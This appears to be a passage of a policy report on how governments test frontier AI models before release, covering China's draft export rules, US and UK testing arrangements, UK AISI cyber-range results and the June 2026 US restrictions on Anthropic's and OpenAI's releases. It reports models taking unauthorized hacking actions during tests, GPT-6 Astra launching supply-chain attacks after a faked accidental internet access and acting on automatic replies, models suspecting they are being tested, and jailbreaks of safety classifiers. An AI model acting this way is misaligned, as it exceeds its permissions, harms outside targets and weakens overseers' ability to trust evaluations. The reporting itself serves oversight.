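The largest change may come from export law. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that the draft would ban the export of AI with strong abilities to write and run malicious code, escape test environments or copy itself. Developers would need a license to export a frontier model's weights or source code if the model meets any one of three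 criteria:

- at least two trillion parameters
- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as in the 2023 US order
- a place in the top ten of a recognized ranking

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a narrower scope, covering only models trained on "important data" that also meet the size or ranking test. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the restrictions would not cover access through an API or an app. The public could comment until November 15, and there appears to be no final version yet.

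One part of the draft rules already applies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance until the final rules take effect. This duty covers licensing a technology to someone abroad, which could arguably include publishing a new model's weights under an open license. The ministries plan "automatic licensing" for open-source exports, and Colville questions whether this will amount to more than extra paperwork. Even so, the draft would give Chinese authorities a reason to look at a model's cyber abilities before its weights leave the country, which the filing system does not.

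Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries announced their proposal.

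## Voluntary testing before release in the United States and Britain

American and British officials test some models before release with the developers' consent, but no law gives them the right to do so. The arrangements began with research agreements in 2024. In June 2026 the US government added a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities, and it has kept the details of that process confidential.

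Voluntary access has sometimes come faster than access under a legal regime. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while EU officials were still seeking access.

### The agreements with CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the government could not fine a company for breaking its promise to share a model with the institute.

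Britain had started a little earlier. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and in April it agreed with the US institute to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes then evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December 2024. AISI has since added partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

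OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the few detailed public accounts of what the US testers found. According to OpenAI, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. The testers used that access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws, which they first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from using. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The early access evidently helped, but CAISI seems to have found the flaws when people were already using the product.

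On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements' emphasis had moved from safety research toward national security, and one of their purposes is now to inform the government about international competition in AI. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards for testing. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and CAISI can run them in classified environments.

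CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading unreleased models. NIST did not name the models. The total seems to include tests after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model before release. CAISI also tests models from companies that have not signed, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it assessed with UK AISI in July 2026.

NIST's announcements give no minimum testing period. They also mention no commitment by a company to delay a release until CAISI has finished testing or to fix the problems it finds. The May announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements". Of the five things a law can grant an authority, these agreements provide pre-release access and some advance knowledge of upcoming models, for as long as the company cooperates.

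### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defenses, but section 3 deals with new models.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, acts for the Department of War. A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, but the wording is unclear about whether that means setting the threshold or judging each model. The director may well do both. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI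 executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the NSA will set the threshold, while Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that the director makes the final decision on which models meet it.

Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger can cover a model that used little compute. It would miss a model that is very good at biology but mediocre at hacking, even if that model were dangerous. Officials can apply it to an unreleased model only if the developer brings the model to them.

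The order told the same departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

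The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the government finds a serious problem, the developer can fix it before even a limited release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the terms of the order. A developer also does not have to wait for the government to finish its tests. The order does not specify when the access period ends for a model that goes straight to the public, as many open-weight models do.

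The 2026 order nearly reverses the 2023 one, which required reports but gave officials no access to models. Officials may now get to use a model, but only if its developer volunteers it.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause prevents officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licensing system, but it does not remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Later in June, the government nevertheless restricted releases of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

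It is also unclear how the framework fits with the CAISI agreements. In May the government described CAISI as the AI industry's primary point of contact for testing. Four weeks later the order gave the main decision to the NSA and made the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, one of several bodies that the lead departments consult. A developer with a strong new model might therefore deal with CAISI on biological risks and with the NSA on hacking, possibly during the same few weeks before release.

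### The postponed signing and the length of access

Trump had been expected to sign the order in late May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had already invited AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and the text Trump eventually signed is nearly identical, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

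The main change was the length of government access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead departments consult. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory. The administration had therefore moved a long way toward the industry's position by June, although the final limit is still about twice what some companies asked for.

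Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how much the difference could matter. Anthropic used it internally from February 24, 2026 and released it to partners on April 7. The table shows when the government's access would have begun if Anthropic had kept the April date and allowed the longest possible access.

| Length of access | Access begins | Compared with first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | March 24 | 28 days after |
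| 30 days | March 8 | 12 days after |
| 90 days | January 7 | 48 days before |

With 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to give officials an unfinished checkpoint from before its own staff could use the model, or postpone the partner release to about May 25. With 30 days' notice, officials could have tested for a month without delaying the release, though probably on a version Anthropic was still changing. Fourteen days' notice would have given them a version closer to the final model but very little time to test it.

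Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step for American leadership in AI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI also called it a step forward, but on the same day asked for a binding national framework that would require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects that business interests are part of the reason, since large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones, and such rules could keep cheap Chinese models out of the US market. That doesn't make OpenAI's proposal bad, but legislators should probably consider its effect on smaller developers.

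Mondaq warns that the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. This seems plausible for companies that want government contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a related concern about trusted partners. If officials help decide who gets a model early, they could use that influence against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had challenged the label in court.

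### A framework that the public cannot read

The framework was due on August 1, 2026. Three days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary.

The administration met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September.

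By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The main objection, made in Stan's (2026) *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, is that the big companies have read the rules and their smaller competitors have not. The White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer would have to decide whether to submit a model without knowing how long the review takes, how the government protects the model's weights, or what happens if the NSA decides the model qualifies. The order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property but leaves the specifics to the framework.

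Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because the test tasks could show foreign governments which abilities the NSA worries about most, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. China keeps secret the questions its officials use to test models but publishes the standard for companies' own tests, and the EU publishes its rules on access. The White House could publish the steps, the time limits and the protections for developers while keeping the benchmark classified.

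Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the framework works. Outsiders cannot tell from the order whether any developer has used the framework, how many of the 30 days the government got, or whether the NSA has designated a model.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies cannot be taken to court for ignoring it. An external audit could make a company's own safety checks more reliable, but it would not give the government access to an unreleased model.

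### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI also tests models under voluntary agreements, but it publishes much more about the results. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two ways it tested the model's hacking abilities.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Until April 2025, no model had completed any of UK AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed an average of 73% of them over five runs.

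These challenges test single skills, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

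UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It did not claim more, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result may also understate what the model can do, because the model was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit for each attempt, 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

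UK AISI soon repeated the tests on a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, the increase from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. A real improvement is more likely, though, because no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. Officials who relied on the first result would have had an outdated picture of the model within about a month.

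*That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. Neither the article nor UK AISI's report gives the dates. The results were public by April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, when Willison (2026) linked to them on his blog. The tests may have begun before the announcement, since "early access" suggests this and a week would be a short time to run the tests and write the report. It is not clear whether Anthropic knew the results when it decided to limit the model to selected partners.

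Officials can also use such results to prepare for models that they cannot test before release. In 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on its hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, the first open-weight models to match the April version of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward, and developers of open models may need longer to catch up.

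### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, are a better example of voluntary pre-release access because OpenAI published some of the findings the day it released the model. UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets without being asked, rather than how well it could hack.

In July 2026, during UK AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some were directed at real people and organizations. Testing dangerous models before release can thus cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. UK AISI reported on October 1 that it had changed its security and that more work remained.

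UK AISI avoided that danger with Astra by simulating the whole test environment. Other AI models wrote the replies that real computer systems would have given, so Astra could not reach a real network. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, and the simulation made it appear to have been given internet access by accident. UK AISI then watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that many people use.

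OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on September 3, reports that Astra showed the unauthorized behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. When they ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after getting only an automatic reply, even when its reasoning showed that it had recognized the reply as automatic.

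UK AISI published its own report on September 28, 25 days after the launch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main comparison, in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's report gave 12% for Astra, and neither account explains the difference. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments at launch, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

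OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious cases of misbehavior by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly on that basis, it described Astra as the better behaved of the two. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's report on its own tests would have missed the worse behavior on the hacking exercise, which is the best argument in this case for letting an outside body use the model.

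The findings have two important limits. UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the public version should be much harder to use in this way. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI could not rule out that Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, which would make the test weaker evidence about its behavior elsewhere. However, in earlier incidents, some models from other companies wrongly concluded that their surroundings were fake and then attacked real targets.

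OpenAI has not published how long UK AISI had the model. On August 7, the company first announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, citing internal tests and expert assessments. It launched Astra 27 days later. Judging by the dates, UK AISI probably did much of its work in those weeks, because it built the new test around recent incidents. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, including two days of fast access. It did not consider low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, because the period was too short and Astra was too aware of being tested.

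### A harder test after the launch

UK AISI published another result on Astra on December 1, 2026, almost three months after the launch. After testing Mythos Preview, it had said it would build better-defended ranges, and "Zero Energy" is the hardest so far. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security controls, and UK AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in all 11 runs it completed, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

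| UK AISI test | When UK AISI had the model | When results became public |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | Early access, dates unpublished | By April 14, a week after the announcement |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Unpublished | May 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized attacks | Before launch, dates unpublished | September 3 in OpenAI's report, September 28 in its own |
| GPT-6 Astra, "Zero Energy" | Unpublished | December 1, 89 days after launch |

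"Zero Energy" was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards and some Windows protections were off, and no security staff were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a configuration mistake that let the models reach internal systems from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

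The test also shows why a few days of access may not be enough. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so a tester running one copy at a time could finish only one such run in three days. Running many copies at once would help if the developer allowed enough use of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with $429 for its predecessor. Faster models may make some tests quicker, but testers will probably have to keep building harder ranges, as UK AISI has done since April.

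## Two releases the US government restricted in June 2026

The executive order of June 2 ruled out a licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials knew about both launches in advance.

### What officials had seen before June 9

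Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the cybersecurity program that already had Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems) checked requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to err toward blocking too much, and reported that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The public release depended heavily on the classifiers because Anthropic considered the underlying model the strongest in the world at cybersecurity.

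A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed US officials several times of its plan to release Fable 5 on June 9, and that they did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Officials also had some access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic did not break that total down, so the US government's share may have been small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that UK AISI was still testing the safeguards when the model came out and had already made some progress in getting around them.

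Officials later complained that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse that the June 2 order called for, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The complaint is weak because Anthropic describes the clearinghouse as a body for handling software vulnerabilities, which would not obviously approve new models. The order's testing framework did not exist yet either, so a company that wanted official approval on June 9 had nowhere to apply.

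### The directive of June 12

The directive followed a report in which researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, described a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon called senior officials about it on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were still collecting evidence about Fable 5 after its public release.

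An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could give any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

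The letter did not bar US citizens from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night about having to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

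### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", publicly defended the directive. Nolan reports him saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly after he refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials therefore seem to have objected to the company's reaction as much as to the flaw.

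In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and denied that it was based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a representative asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the 90-minute demand, so any new evaluation must have been quick. Officials may also have relied on what government testers had learned before launch, but then it is hard to see why they had not objected earlier.

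Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other models. It later reported that every model it tried, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

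Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls, partly because the controls took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems.

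The public evidence favors Anthropic on whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new, although much of it comes from the company and the government has not published its own. It is harder to judge what the bypass meant for the safeguards as a whole. An official who learns of one hole can reasonably suspect others, and UK AISI's progress before launch supports that suspicion. But this would have been a better reason for further testing with a deadline than for the restriction. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern, so the company could not tell from it what fix would be enough.

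Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court. Sacks denied any connection. The limits on OpenAI's launch two weeks later give his denial some support, though they were much milder.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA did not think its changes were good enough and asked for more, a US official told Axios.

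On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could then restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

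Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Such approval is close to the preclearance that the June 2 order ruled out.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes. CAISI may have considered the safeguards strong in general and still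 wanted this gap closed, but there appears to be no public CAISI report that would confirm this or rule it out.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- Anthropic staff and computing power to help officials with their tests
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and a chance to test the fixes
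- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

The promise of early access mostly extends what Anthropic was already doing. Like the CAISI agreements, it doesn't guarantee a minimum testing period or a delay.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find it. With such a scale, Anthropic and the officials could at least have argued about the same questions on June 12. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. Officials may be reluctant, though, to rely on a scale that the developers wrote.

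### Export controls as a means of stopping a model

Export controls let the government require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. For civilian products with military uses, the main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through regulations. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", so the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

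BIS can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for particular transactions. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. These letters are quick because BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments. Kessler testified that they also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

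Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, according to Mayer Brown. One is the 2018 Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both were written for other purposes, and Mayer Brown raises three doubts about applying them to Fable 5.

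The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not say which item people would need Fable 5 for. Earlier US controls had covered model weights, which are easier to treat as information that can leave the country.

A larger doubt concerns hosted models, because the user receives answers but not a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

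The government's best reply is probably that a model's answer can itself be technology. If a model writes working attack code for someone abroad, dangerous code has left the country even though the weights have not. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been concerned only with such outputs and not claiming power over models in general. But this argument would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and the directive also stopped foreign users from asking Fable 5 to summarize a contract.

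The letter applies worldwide, which is also hard to reconcile with a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries. The government could argue that a foreign spy agency can pose as an ordinary customer anywhere, so a narrower ban would be easy to evade. But that argument would apply to almost any online service, and a judge might want evidence that such an agency had tried. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter.

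Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the directive. On June 18, House members sent Lutnick a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), about what they called a significant new use of export powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls 12 days later, which may have left the court little to decide.

Even if the power is lawful, it is a clumsy way to stop a dangerous release. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the directive did nothing about American criminals. The directive worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that use these models to review which of their foreign employees have access. If developers built similar checks into their own services, the next such order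 might leave a model online for most Americans. Export controls would also do little about an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded.

The directive also shut out allies, including the EU's ENISA. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aims because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defense, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that foreign buyers may look for other suppliers, possibly Chinese ones. The administration has a program to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, said the directive had made the strategy behind that program irrelevant, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy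 runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A developer that expects bad news to lead to an overnight ban has a reason to report less of it, at least while reporting is voluntary.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again. Sol is the most capable of the series' three models. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and agreed when officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. It released the models to everyone on July 9.

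OpenAI wrote only that it had "previewed" the capabilities, which could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of testing by officials. It is also unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) puts the number at about 20 and, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved them customer by customer. If officials had to approve each customer, the arrangement was close to a license, whereas just sending them the names would have been notice.

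Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. The government had not published a definition of that level, but Sol was near it. On a test of how far a model can get in turning software flaws into attacks, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Sol did not reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, because it found flaws in web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

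OpenAI accepted the limits but objected to making them the norm. It argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks and wanted to work out a repeatable process with the administration. According to Axios, OpenAI was still in daily technical talks with officials on July 3 and did not know what they had discussed with Anthropic. The table shows who outside the two companies could use each model.

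| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | The public | Glasswing partners | Not yet launched |
| June 12 to June 26 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet launched |
| June 26 to June 30 | Nobody | Approved US organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 1 to July 8 | The public | Approved US organizations, with talks on wider access | About 20 partners |
| From July 9 | The public | Selected partners | The public |

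### Why a request was enough for OpenAI

With Fable 5, officials had notice and some access but did not ask for a delay when it would have caused little disruption. Three days after the launch, they had to use a law that wasn't written for testing models, which led to the recall of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With GPT-5.6, officials intervened before the launch. OpenAI's customers got the new models two weeks later than they might have, but nobody lost a tool they were already using.

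Officials may need more than early access and a voluntary request. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were offline, and The Next Web argues that the shutdown had given the voluntary process "teeth". In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. OpenAI might have agreed to the same request in May, but the events of June don't show whether it would have.

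The threat may work even if the legal basis is weak. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied within about five hours, and a customer filed the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes. A developer that fought such an order in court could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled, while one that accepts a limited launch can expect to wait about as long and avoid the penalties. That is a strong reason to cooperate, but cooperating requires each company to guess what officials will tolerate. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

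## Newer laws and bills in the United States and Australia

When federal officials restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, they relied on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically about frontier models. These laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious accidents, but none seems to require them to tell the state about a model before releasing it, or to let officials test it. California's advisers, members of Congress, Anthropic and the Australian government have all proposed going further.

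### California's SB 53

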